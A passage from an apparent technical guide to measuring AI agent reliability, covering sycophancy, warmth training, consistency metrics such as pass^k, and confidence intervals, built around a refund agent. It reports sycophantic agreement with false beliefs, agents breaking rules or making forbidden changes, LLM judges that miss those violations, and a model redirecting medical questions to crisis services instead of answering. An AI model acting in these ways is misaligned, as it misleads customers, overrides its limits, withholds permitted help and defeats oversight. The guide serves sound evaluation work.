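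Three LLM judges applied the scale to 838 conversations and clearly separated chatbots told to flatter the user from chatbots told to challenge the user. This was an easy test, because the instructions made the two kinds of chatbot very different.

Praise and false agreement need separate criteria. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* that models represent the two separately, and that researchers can strengthen or weaken one without changing the other. A developer might therefore remove the compliments and leave the false agreement. An agent could then pass the rubric's "no flattery" question while agreeing with a customer who insists that the shop accepts returns for 60 days when the limit is 30. The shop should check for false agreement under accuracy.

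### Training for warmth

The shop might respond to complaints about coldness by training its agent to be friendlier. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested how such training affects accuracy. They told GPT-4o to make the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations warmer without changing the meaning or the facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

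The original models were wrong on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average, by 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and by 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. In the paper's illustration, a user who is feeling down says that the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

The researchers looked for other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics benchmarks, apart from one small model on one benchmark. Their answers were shorter, but a gap of 6.99 points remained after adjusting for length. The team also trained three of the original models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, which suggested that the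 warmth, rather than the retraining, caused the extra errors. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), tested the cold style on only two models and stated its conclusion more firmly, as the later change of title shows.

Shi and colleagues replied in October 2026 that the experiment lacked a control trained on the same conversations in their original wording. They ran this control on three models of about 8 billion parameters, using 15,870 conversations from the same source. They found that retraining could lower accuracy even without added warmth. Llama's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 39% to 25% after training on the original replies, but was 41% after training on the warm ones. On TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, which Ibrahim and colleagues had also used, the warm version was more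 accurate than the control in four of nine comparisons across the three models, less accurate in four and level in one.

Of the two controls, cold retraining did little harm in the earlier experiment, while retraining on the original replies did a lot in the study by Shi and colleagues. Their study used almost ten times as many conversations and only small models, and either difference could make retraining more damaging. It shows that retraining can cause losses that look like an effect of warmth, but it doesn't show that this happened in the earlier experiment.

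Instructions in the prompt can change a model's tone without retraining it. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply, its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 73% to 62%. Telling it to be warm about feelings but direct about facts avoided the loss. However, the instruction to be warm in every reply raised Llama's accuracy on mathematics problems from 39% to 65%, possibly because the longer prompt helped it to reason. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) reports that, among 13 open-weight models, playing an agreeable character made some much more sycophantic but had no effect or the opposite effect on others.

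Warmth can therefore reduce accuracy, but the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the model and on how developers make it warmer. The shop can't look up the effect for its own agent, so it should rerun its accuracy tests after any change to tone, even a change of a few words in the prompt.

### Keeping tone and accuracy apart

Even if an agent's accuracy stays the same, graders can confuse its tone with its accuracy, as when Im's LLM judges passed agents that had politely made forbidden changes. Evaluators can detect this by varying tone and content separately. Cheng and colleagues had 804 participants read a reply that was either sycophantic or not, in a style that was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Sycophantic content made participants feel more in the right, while style had no significant effect. If every sycophantic reply had also been warm, the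 researchers couldn't have told which feature was responsible.

The shop could write 100 courteous messages confirming the correct $48 refund for the lamp, and rewrite each one curtly. It would then copy both sets but change the item and amount to the glasses and $35, which is the wrong refund. In this invented result, the table gives the share of each set that a tone judge passes:

| | Right refund | Wrong refund |
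|---|---|---|
| Courteous wording | 90% | 70% |
| Curt wording | 20% | 5% |

The wording in each row is the same apart from the item and the amount, so the two figures should match. But the judge takes off 15 to 20 points for a wrong refund, which means it is partly grading accuracy. The same messages can test an accuracy judge, whose verdicts should change with the refund but not with the wording.

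One remedy is to hide the outcome from the tone judge, which should see the agent's messages but not the database, the answer key or the other graders' verdicts. The harness can also replace items and amounts with placeholders. It can't disguise a refusal, so the shop should compare the tone of refusals only with that of other refusals.

Evaluators should also vary the customer's mood while keeping the facts fixed, since an agent may make more mistakes when a customer is upset. Shi and colleagues took 1,664 test questions and added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks before or after each one. Llama's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred the user to crisis services instead of answering. On other tasks, the remarks made little difference or helped.

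When the shop reports tone separately, it should give the overall score and separate scores for successful and failed trials. A high tone score on failed trials may be a problem, because a customer who receives a friendly confirmation of a refund that never happened may wait weeks before complaining.

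## Measuring consistency across runs and situations

If two customers each report a broken $48 lamp, both should get $48 back, however they word the complaint and whichever day they write. To find out whether an agent manages this, evaluators need three separate tests:

- Repetition: does the agent get the same result when the shop runs an identical task again?
- Rewording: does it get the same result when a customer asks for the same thing in other words?
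- Changed conditions: does it get the same result when something changes that shouldn't matter, such as the date format in the database or the customer's language?

An agent can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, it may be consistent across runs but not across wordings, always refunding the lamp when a customer writes "my order came broken" but always offering a replacement when a customer writes "my order turned up in bits".

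Evaluators should first measure how much an agent's results vary when it repeats the same task, because the other consistency results are hard to interpret without this. If an agent succeeds in 80% of trials of a task, two trials with identical wording will end differently 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Someone who ran the task once with each of two wordings could easily mistake this variation for sensitivity to wording.

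### At least one success, or nothing but successes

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and its trials are independent, then k trials all fail with probability (1 − p)^k and all succeed with probability p^k. This gives two measures:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Pass@k is the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in k trials, and pass^k is the probability that it succeeds in all k. For an agent with an 80% chance of success on each trial, pass@3 is 99.2% and pass^3 is 51.2%.

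The usual estimator of pass@k comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Yao, Shinn and colleagues proposed pass^k for customer-service agents in *τ-bench* (2024). The best agents at the time, such as one built on GPT-4o, succeeded on fewer than half of the benchmark's tasks, and their pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

Nobody knows p, so evaluators run n trials, count c successes and estimate both measures from the counts. They imagine drawing k of the n trials at random, without putting any back. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, there are C(n, k) possible draws. Of these, C(n − c, k) contain only failures and C(c, k) contain only successes:

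pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

For example, an agent might succeed in four of five trials. With k = 3, there are ten ways to draw three of those trials. Only one trial failed, so every draw includes at least one success, and the estimate of pass@3 is 1. Four of the ten draws contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.4.

Putting the observed rate of 0.8 into the original formulas is simpler, and gives 0.992 for pass@3 and 0.512 for pass^3, but this shortcut is wrong on average. If an agent's true success rate is 0.8 and evaluators repeat the five-trial experiment many times, the shortcut's estimates of pass^3 average 0.585, while the counting formula's average 0.512, the true value. The shortcut underestimates pass@k on average.

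The counting formula is right on average but can be far off for a single task. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent with eight successes in ten trials, for which pass^8 is 2.2%, and presents this as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 16.8%. For ten trials, the formula gives 100% after ten successes, 20% after nine, 2.2% after eight and zero after seven or fewer. At a true rate of 80%, these estimates average 16.8% over many experiments.

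### When some tasks are harder than others

A suite's average success rate is not enough to work out pass^k. Suppose the agent always succeeds at one task and succeeds at another half the time. Its average rate is 0.75, and 0.75^3 is 0.42. The true pass^3 is the average of the two tasks' own values:

(1^3 + 0.5^3) / 2 ≈ 0.56

Anthropic illustrates pass^k with an agent that succeeds 75% of the time and so passes three trials in a row about 42% of the time. This calculation is correct for one task with a 75% success rate, but not for a suite that averages 75% when success rates differ between tasks. For such a suite, calculating from the average understates pass^k and overstates pass@k. For example, if an agent always passes half the tasks and passes the other half 50% of the time, calculating from the average gives a pass@3 of 0.98, but the correct value is 0.94.

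The figure of 0.42 is the chance that three customers all get what they need when each brings one of the two requests at random. Pass^k measures the chance that all three succeed when they bring the same request, which is 0.56 on average.

The difference grows with k. The average raised to the tenth power is 0.06, but the true pass^10 is still 0.50 because the agent never fails the easier task. As k increases, pass^k approaches the share of tasks that the agent never fails, and pass@k approaches the share that it can solve at all.

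Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of trials, and it succeeded all 20 times on 47.53% of tasks (its pass^20). If it had been equally likely to succeed at every task, its pass^20 would have been about 0.03%, so its failures must be concentrated in particular tasks.

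The smaller Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.70% of trials. It solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once, but only 10.93% every time. The two models are 15 points apart on average success and 37 points apart on pass^20, so the average understates the difference between them for a company that wants to hand over whole categories of work.

Anthropic recommends pass@k where one success is enough, and pass^k where users expect the agent to work every time. Using pass@k also assumes someone can pick out the successful attempt. A programmer can run tests on ten proposed fixes and keep one that passes, but the shop can't issue a customer three refunds and keep the right one. Each customer gets one trial, so the average success rate still gives the share of customers who get the right refund. The shop can use the results for each task, or pass^k, to see which kinds of request it can leave to the agent.

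Some evaluators report the gap between pass@k and pass^k, but a small gap doesn't always mean that an agent succeeds reliably. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, treats a smaller gap as better. On one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash had a pass@3 of 0.542 and a pass^3 of 0.312, a gap of 0.230. On another group of 18 tasks, its gap was zero because it failed every attempt.

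### Twelve measures of reliability

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power judge a system's reliability by whether it succeeds repeatedly, how it copes with faults, whether anyone can tell when it is about to fail, and how much damage a failure does. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) turn these concerns into four dimensions with twelve measures. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

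| Dimension | Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is its success rate, averaged over tasks |
| | Types of action | 1 minus the average difference between runs in their mix of actions (Jensen–Shannon divergence) |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps that must change to turn one run into another (Levenshtein distance) |
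| | Resources | exp(−v), where v is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over cost, time and similar quantities |
| Robustness | Faults, environment and wording (three measures) | Accuracy under the change divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success |
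| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity in tasks where it broke one |

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, using only the Brier score to measure predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average because high scores elsewhere could hide a rare disaster.

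Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents answered 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of general assistance that involves web browsing and files, and attempted the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench. Each agent ran every task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to zero wherever it could be adjusted. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences on busy servers. They acknowledge that agents may need a higher temperature to do their best work, in which case these results overstate how consistent the agents would be.

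### Consistent failure

The formula for outcome consistency starts from the variance of a task's results, p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives (2p − 1)². With five runs, only three scores are possible for a task:

| Successes in five runs | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

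An agent that fails every time scores as high on outcome consistency as one that always succeeds. Princeton University's page *Claude 3 Haiku* lists the model's accuracy on the airline tasks as 20.5% but its outcome consistency as 0.761. On GAIA, the least accurate agent got 12.9% of the answers right but tied for the best outcome consistency, 0.84, according to the university's *Benchmark* page.

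Outcome consistency is only partly independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. If an agent's overall accuracy is a, its average outcome consistency can't fall below (2a − 1)². This minimum is 0.55 at an accuracy of 12.9% and 0 at 50%. Outcome consistency is therefore most informative when comparing agents of similar accuracy.

The paper's preprint used a faulty formula that gave a consistency score of 0 to every task with mixed results, so an agent that succeeded in four of five runs scored the same as one that succeeded in three. The final version uses a corrected formula, so its scores are not comparable with those in the preprint.

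With the corrected formula, the researchers still found outcome consistency low. Princeton University's page *Agent* lists GPT-5.5's overall consistency as 0.84 on the airline tasks but 0.61 on the more open-ended GAIA tasks. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models can solve a task in more ways, though some of the effect could come from the formula, since weak models consistently fail many tasks.

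Their main finding is that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability, moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA. This is partly due to how they calculate the overall score. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which combines both benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. Robustness makes up a third of the overall score and hardly varies, since no agent scores below 0.84 on it. The separate measures are better evidence, and GPT-5.5's results on GAIA show that it is capable but often fails to repeat its successes.

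In late November 2026 the tracker still covered the same 15 models, the newest being GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Evidence on later models is limited. Claude Opus 5 was fairly steady on the tasks that Li and colleagues tested, and in DMAIC-Bench GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3 on one group of tasks. Neither result covers rewording, faults or stated confidence.

The Princeton researchers objected in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that NIST treated the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, because a single run can't distinguish an agent that fails the same tasks every time from one that fails different tasks each time.

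### Rewording the request

To test the effect of rewording, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five versions of each instruction in the style of hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and missing capitals. A question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" On the airline tasks, the simulated customer used this style throughout the conversation.

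An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.90 on this measure. Across both benchmarks, the 15 agents scored between 0.76 and 0.96, and on GAIA alone between 0.66 and 1.00. Newer models generally did somewhat better. The researchers attribute the larger drops on GAIA to the freedom it gives the agent. On an airline task, only a few tool calls make sense, so a slight misreading often does no harm, but on GAIA it can lead the agent to run a different web search, and later steps build on the mistake.

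A rewording test is fair only if the new version asks for the same thing. GPT-4o was told to preserve the meaning when it reworded the tasks, but the automatic clean-up removed only formatting leftovers and versions shorter than ten characters. In one of the paper's examples, from a stronger rewording setting than the one used for the main results, a passenger's three checked bags become "a few bags with me". An agent could reasonably take those for hand luggage and charge a different fee. Evaluators should have a person read the rewordings, or at least those where the agent's results change.

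The ratio of accuracies also doesn't show changes that cancel out. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to pass and pass ten it used to fail, the ratio is still 1. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) avoids this by comparing results task by task and counting how many improve and how many get worse. The shop could do the same with five trials per wording, which would also show whether the change is larger than the usual variation between runs.

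### Faults and changed formats

For the fault test, the researchers simulated faults in 20% of the agents' calls to tools and outside services. Three quarters of these faults were timeouts, server errors or messages that the agent had made too many requests. Twelve of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their normal accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues found it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures well but have trouble with changes in wording.

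The fault test may have been easier. In the paper's pseudocode, the software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error, and the retries succeed 30%, 50% and 70% of the time. All three retries fail for 10.5% of failed calls (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so an error reaches the agent in about 2.1% of all calls. If the real code works this way, an agent that makes 20 calls in a task sees no errors about 65% of the time.

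The pseudocode also leaves out refunds that go through just before the connection fails, the fault that would worry the shop most. In the pseudocode, a call that ends in an error never reaches the tool, so the agent can safely try again. In a real payment system, the refund can go through despite the error, and an agent that tries again pays the customer twice, for a total of $96. The shop should simulate this case and check that the agent looks up the payment before it repeats the refund.

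To test the effect of changes to the environment, the researchers altered how tools presented information but not the information itself. For example, they renamed the field "flight_number" to "flightNumber" and changed 14:00 to 2:00 PM. Most agents handled this easily too. The researchers note that they tested only a small part of what changes in real systems, where developers may reorganise a whole database.

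### A different customer or language

Rabanser and colleagues count translation as a kind of rewording, but their tests varied only the customer's style. A shop with German customers would need to run its own test in German. It could ask a native speaker to write the broken-order complaint in German, leaving the account, policy and answer key unchanged. The refund should still be $48, though the form of address should change.

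If the agent does worse in German, it may have trouble understanding the customer or applying an English policy to a German conversation. Running the test again with a translated policy would help separate these causes. The simulated customer may also make more mistakes in German than in English, so someone who reads German should check a sample of the transcripts.

The customer's mood often shouldn't affect the result either, but it did when Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks to the medical questions they gave Llama. The lower scores with realistic users in PersonaCUABench are weaker evidence of inconsistency, because those users sometimes left out requirements from the original instructions.

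An agent that always refunds the lamp would be perfectly consistent across languages, moods and wordings, so these tests also need tasks where the glasses are the broken item. If returns close after 30 days, the shop can also test whether the agent accepts a return on a 29-day-old order and refuses one on a 31-day-old order.

The results apply only to the conditions the shop tested. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence for the exact configuration in use. When the prompt, policy, model or a tool changes, the developers should retest whatever the change affects. The claim "The agent refunds correctly 95% of the time" would then cover only one version of the agent, handling written complaints in English under the current refund policy, and would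 count a double refund as a failure.

### Knowing when it has failed

Some failures matter less if the agent can identify them. The shop's staff could check every refund the agent was unsure about, but this works only if the agent tends to be less sure when it is wrong. To test this, Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it finished a task.

An agent is well *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. Suppose the shop's agent gets 70 of 100 refunds right and states 70% confidence in every one. Its calibration is perfect, but staff can't tell which 30 refunds to check. If it instead stated 90% for every correct refund and 20% for every wrong one, staff could find all the errors, although its calibration would be slightly worse. *Discrimination* is this ability to separate correct results from wrong ones. The Brier score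 reflects both calibration and discrimination. Subtracted from 1 so that higher is better, it is 0.79 for the agent that always says 70% and 0.98 for the other.

Recent models were better calibrated than older ones, and Claude models generally did best. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that consistently understated its chances of success. Calibration was much worse on the airline tasks, where every agent was too confident. It looked even worse before the researchers removed the faulty airline tasks, because an agent that is rightly confident appears overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

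Discrimination improved in recent models on the airline tasks but not noticeably on GAIA. Averaged over both benchmarks, it ranged from 0.54 to 0.75, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the airline tasks, most agents' confidence was useless for choosing which results to accept. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. A shop that had its staff review every low-confidence refund would still miss many incorrect refunds.

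The researchers asked the agents how confident they were because ordinary customers can't inspect the models' internal calculations. But they asked only after the work was done, when the shop would already have paid any refund. To hold back doubtful refunds, the shop would have to ask for the agent's confidence before paying and test that figure separately, because it may be more or less accurate than one given afterwards.

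### How serious the failures are

Two agents with the same success rate can do very different amounts of damage. One may file a complaint under the wrong heading, while the other sends a customer's details to a stranger. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o read the transcripts for broken rules, such as skipping an identity check or refunding the wrong amount, and rate each violation. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1, and each task takes the value of its worst violation. The safety score is then:

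safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity in those tasks)

Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64.1% of its airline tasks, with an average severity of 0.70, so its safety score was 1 − 0.641 × 0.70 = 0.55. The newest models broke far fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common problem across models.

These rates depend on an LLM judge. In Im's experiment, judges from the same company often passed agents that had made forbidden changes, so the true number of violations could be higher. Rabanser and colleagues list their reliance on a judge as a limitation.

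The score also has the weakness that kept safety out of the overall average. An agent that commits a serious violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation in 4%. A shop can tolerate an occasional misfiled complaint more easily than leaked customer data, so it should count serious violations separately and set its own limit for them.

### Whether capable agents become reliable anyway

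Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability is worth measuring because current agents are far from perfect, and agents with the same accuracy can be reliable in very different ways. They are responding to the objection that reliability will follow from capability. They accept that this holds for a perfect agent, which would be perfectly consistent because it never fails and could truthfully state 100% confidence in everything.

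Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of trials on ten tasks. The first always solves the same eight and always fails the other two, so its pass^5 is 80%. The second has an 80% chance on every task, so its pass^5 is 33%. With the first agent, the shop can send the two failing kinds of request to its staff, as long as it recognises them when they arrive. It can't do this with the second agent, which may fail on any task. But if the shop can't recognise the requests that the first agent fails, its customers may prefer the second, because someone whose request fails can write again and will probably succeed.

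The objection is strongest for outcome consistency, which has to rise as accuracy approaches 100% and can't be lower than 0.96 at 99% accuracy. The objection is much weaker for the severity of failures, since the remaining 1% could include the leak of customer data. High accuracy on one set of wordings also doesn't guarantee high accuracy on others.

### Whether an agent should always be consistent

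Another objection is that consistency can be undesirable. Someone who asks an agent for ten product names, and then asks again, wants different names. An agent that tries several approaches may find a better one or get around an obstacle that would stop an agent with a fixed routine. Variety also helps when pass@k is the right measure, because ten identical fixes are no more likely to include a correct one than a single fix is.

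Rabanser and colleagues agree that higher scores aren't always better, and say that people should weight, drop or reinterpret the measures to suit the use. They consider a consistent path valuable where auditors need to follow the agent's work, and optional elsewhere. But their default formula bases a third of the consistency score on the path. An agent that always reaches the right result at the same cost, but scores 0.6 for its path, gets 0.87 for consistency instead of 1.

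The shop should drop the path from its score and directly test the few steps it cares about, such as the identity check.

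## Turning trials into a score with stated uncertainty

Suppose the shop's agent passes 70 of 100 tasks, with one trial each. If the shop runs the suite again, the agent might pass 67 or 74. If the staff had written 100 other tasks about the same kinds of request, the score might have changed more. Evaluators need to know the size of both effects before they claim that one agent is better than another.

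### Luck in the trials and luck in the tasks

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much an agent's score varies when it repeats the same tasks. The study ran 12 combinations of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. An agent that beats its predecessor by two points in a single run may therefore be no better.

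Tiny differences early in a trial can decide the result. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then one run continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". One of the two went on to search a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole folder and solved the task.

Both of those runs used a temperature of zero, which can change what the test measures. With the nano-agent scaffold, the model DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero, and the spread between runs was the same. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores.

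The choice of tasks matters whenever people use a score to predict results on other tasks. If an agent attempts n independently chosen tasks K times each, the variance of its average score is:

variance = (B + W/K) / n

B is the between-task variance, which measures how much the agent's true success rate varies across tasks. W is the average within-task variance, which measures how much results vary across trials of the same task. For a task with success rate p, the within-task variance is p(1 − p). The square root of the whole expression is the *standard error*, roughly the typical distance between the measured score and the true one.

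Suppose the shop's agent succeeds 90% of the time on each of 60 tasks and 40% of the time on each of the other 40, for an average of 70%. Then B is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06, and W is 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.15. With one trial per task, the standard error is √(0.21/100), or about 4.6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 61% to 79%.

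| Tasks | Trials per task | Total trials | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.6 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 3.0 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 2.5 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.0 points |

Running more trials of each task shrinks only the W part of the formula. B/n stays the same, so the standard error on these 100 tasks can't fall below 2.4 points. Running 500 different tasks once each gives a more precise score with a twentieth of the 10,000 trials.

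A common mistake is to count every trial as a separate task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) simulated 20 tasks with 20 trials each and success rates drawn evenly from 0 to 1. Treating the 400 results as 400 tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct figure was 7.3 points.

Repeating trials is still worthwhile when tasks cost much more than trials. For a fixed budget, the best number of trials per task is √((cost of a task / cost of a trial) × (W/B)). If writing and checking a task takes $20 of the shop's staff time and a trial costs $0.50, the best number is √(40 × 2.5) = 10. If the tasks already exist, it's better to run more of them than to repeat trials. In either case, evaluators need at least two trials on some tasks to separate B from W.

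### Comparing agents on the same tasks

Suppose a rival agent attempts the shop's 100 tasks once each and passes 62. Both agents pass 58 of the tasks, both fail 26, only the shop's agent passes 12, and only the rival passes 4. If the shop treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of the 8-point difference is √(0.70 × 0.30/100 + 0.62 × 0.38/100), or about 6.7 points. The 95% interval runs from −5 to 21 points, so the rival could be the better agent.

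A paired comparison subtracts one agent's result from the other's on each task. The difference is +1 on 12 tasks, −1 on 4 and 0 on the remaining 84. Its average is 0.08, or 8 points, and its variance is 0.16 − 0.08² ≈ 0.154. The standard error is therefore √(0.154/100), or about 3.9 points, and the interval now runs from 0.3 to 15.7 points. Pairing narrows the interval because a hard task usually lowers both agents' results, and the subtraction cancels that shared effect.

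Evaluators can also work out beforehand how many tasks they need. For a paired comparison with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference d, a simplified version of Miller's formula is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / d²

Here v is the variance of the task-by-task differences. With the shop's figures, detecting an 8-point difference takes about 190 tasks. With 100 tasks, the shop would detect it only about half the time. Miller gives an example where detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. Many agent suites fall far short of that, with fewer than 100 tasks.

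Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation between runs, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs of the 500 SWE-bench tasks per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. The calculation accounts only for random variation between runs, so it can establish whether an agent is better on those 500 tasks, but an advantage that small might not carry over to other tasks.

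Comparing more agents produces more false alarms. *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of 65 scientific tasks with five trials each, compares 11 agent configurations in all 55 pairs and finds a clear difference in 45 of them. If all 11 were equally good, 55 tests at the 5% level would still produce two or three differences on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) fits all the models' scores together and then corrects for the number of comparisons. With two models, the method gives the same results as Miller's.

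### When tasks resemble one another

These calculations assume that the tasks are independent. Suppose the shop's 100 tasks are really 20 situations, each in five wordings. An agent that mishandles a situation in one wording will probably mishandle it in others, so the suite contains less information than its size suggests. If each group has m tasks, and r is the correlation between results within a group, the variance grows by a factor of:

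1 + (m − 1)r

With r = 0.5, the variance triples and the standard error rises from 4.6 to 7.9 points. With r = 1, the suite gives only as much information as 20 independent tasks, and the standard error is 10.2 points.

Miller's *clustered standard error* estimates the effect of grouping from the results, so evaluators don't have to guess r. For every pair of tasks in the same group, it multiplies the two scores' differences from the average and adds the product to the variance. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was about three times the simple one. On RACE-H, another reading test with grouped questions, it was only 10% larger.

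Agent suites often contain such groups, for example several repairs to the same software project. The same correction works for paired comparisons when it is applied to the differences between scores instead of the scores themselves.

### Small suites

The interval of 1.96 standard errors assumes that average scores follow a bell curve (the normal approximation), which can be badly wrong for small suites. If an agent passes 19 of 20 tasks, the interval runs from 85% to 105%. If it passes all 20, the interval has zero width, as if the agent could never fail.

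Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, found both faults in results from a 20-question tool-use test. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the approximation.) They then simulated tests with known success rates. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and intervals from smaller tests did worse.

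For pass-or-fail results, they recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. With z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The 95% Wilson interval is 76% to 99% for 19 passes out of 20, and 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20. Miller considers the normal approximation adequate for large tests, and Bowyer and colleagues agree for tests with thousands of questions. Since the Wilson interval does no worse on large tests, evaluators can use it for both small and large ones.

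The Wilson interval assumes one result per task and independent tasks. In the simulations of grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave accurate intervals at every test size. The bootstrap, a popular alternative that *DeltaScience* uses, draws new sets of tasks at random from the existing ones and recalculates the score each time. Its intervals also tended to be too narrow in small tests, so some of the 45 differences in *DeltaScience* may be less certain than they look.

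The comparison between the shop's agent and its rival is also borderline. The paired interval just excluded zero, which suggests a real difference, but the agents' results differed on only 16 tasks, which split 12 to 4. If the agents were equally good, each of those tasks would be like a coin toss, and a split at least that uneven would occur 7.7% of the time. The shop should run more tasks before it announces a winner.

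### This benchmark or all similar tasks

The right standard error depends on what the score is meant to describe. NIST's report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on all similar questions.

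Benchmark accuracy treats the tasks as fixed, so B drops out of the formula. If the shop's agent attempts each of the 100 tasks five times, the standard error is √(0.03/100), or 1.7 points, for benchmark accuracy and 3.0 points for generalized accuracy. The shop needs the smaller figure to check whether an update broke anything on its regression suite, and the larger one to estimate how the agent would handle other requests of the same kind. Neither figure corrects for an unrepresentative suite, such as one drawn only from past complaints.

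The researchers recommend generalized linear mixed models, which statisticians use in many other fields. In a simple version, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

The statistical model assumes that the questions' difficulties are random draws from a bell curve, and estimates them together with the AI models' abilities. Every AI model's results therefore help estimate how hard the questions are.

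Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 AI models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary, the method's estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averaging, but with narrower intervals. Some pairs of AI models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the AI models.

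The method can also separate B from W. The AI models averaged about 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about tables and the other with logical arguments. On the table problems, they were more consistent when they repeated a question (lower W), but their success varied more from one question to another (higher B) than on the logical arguments.

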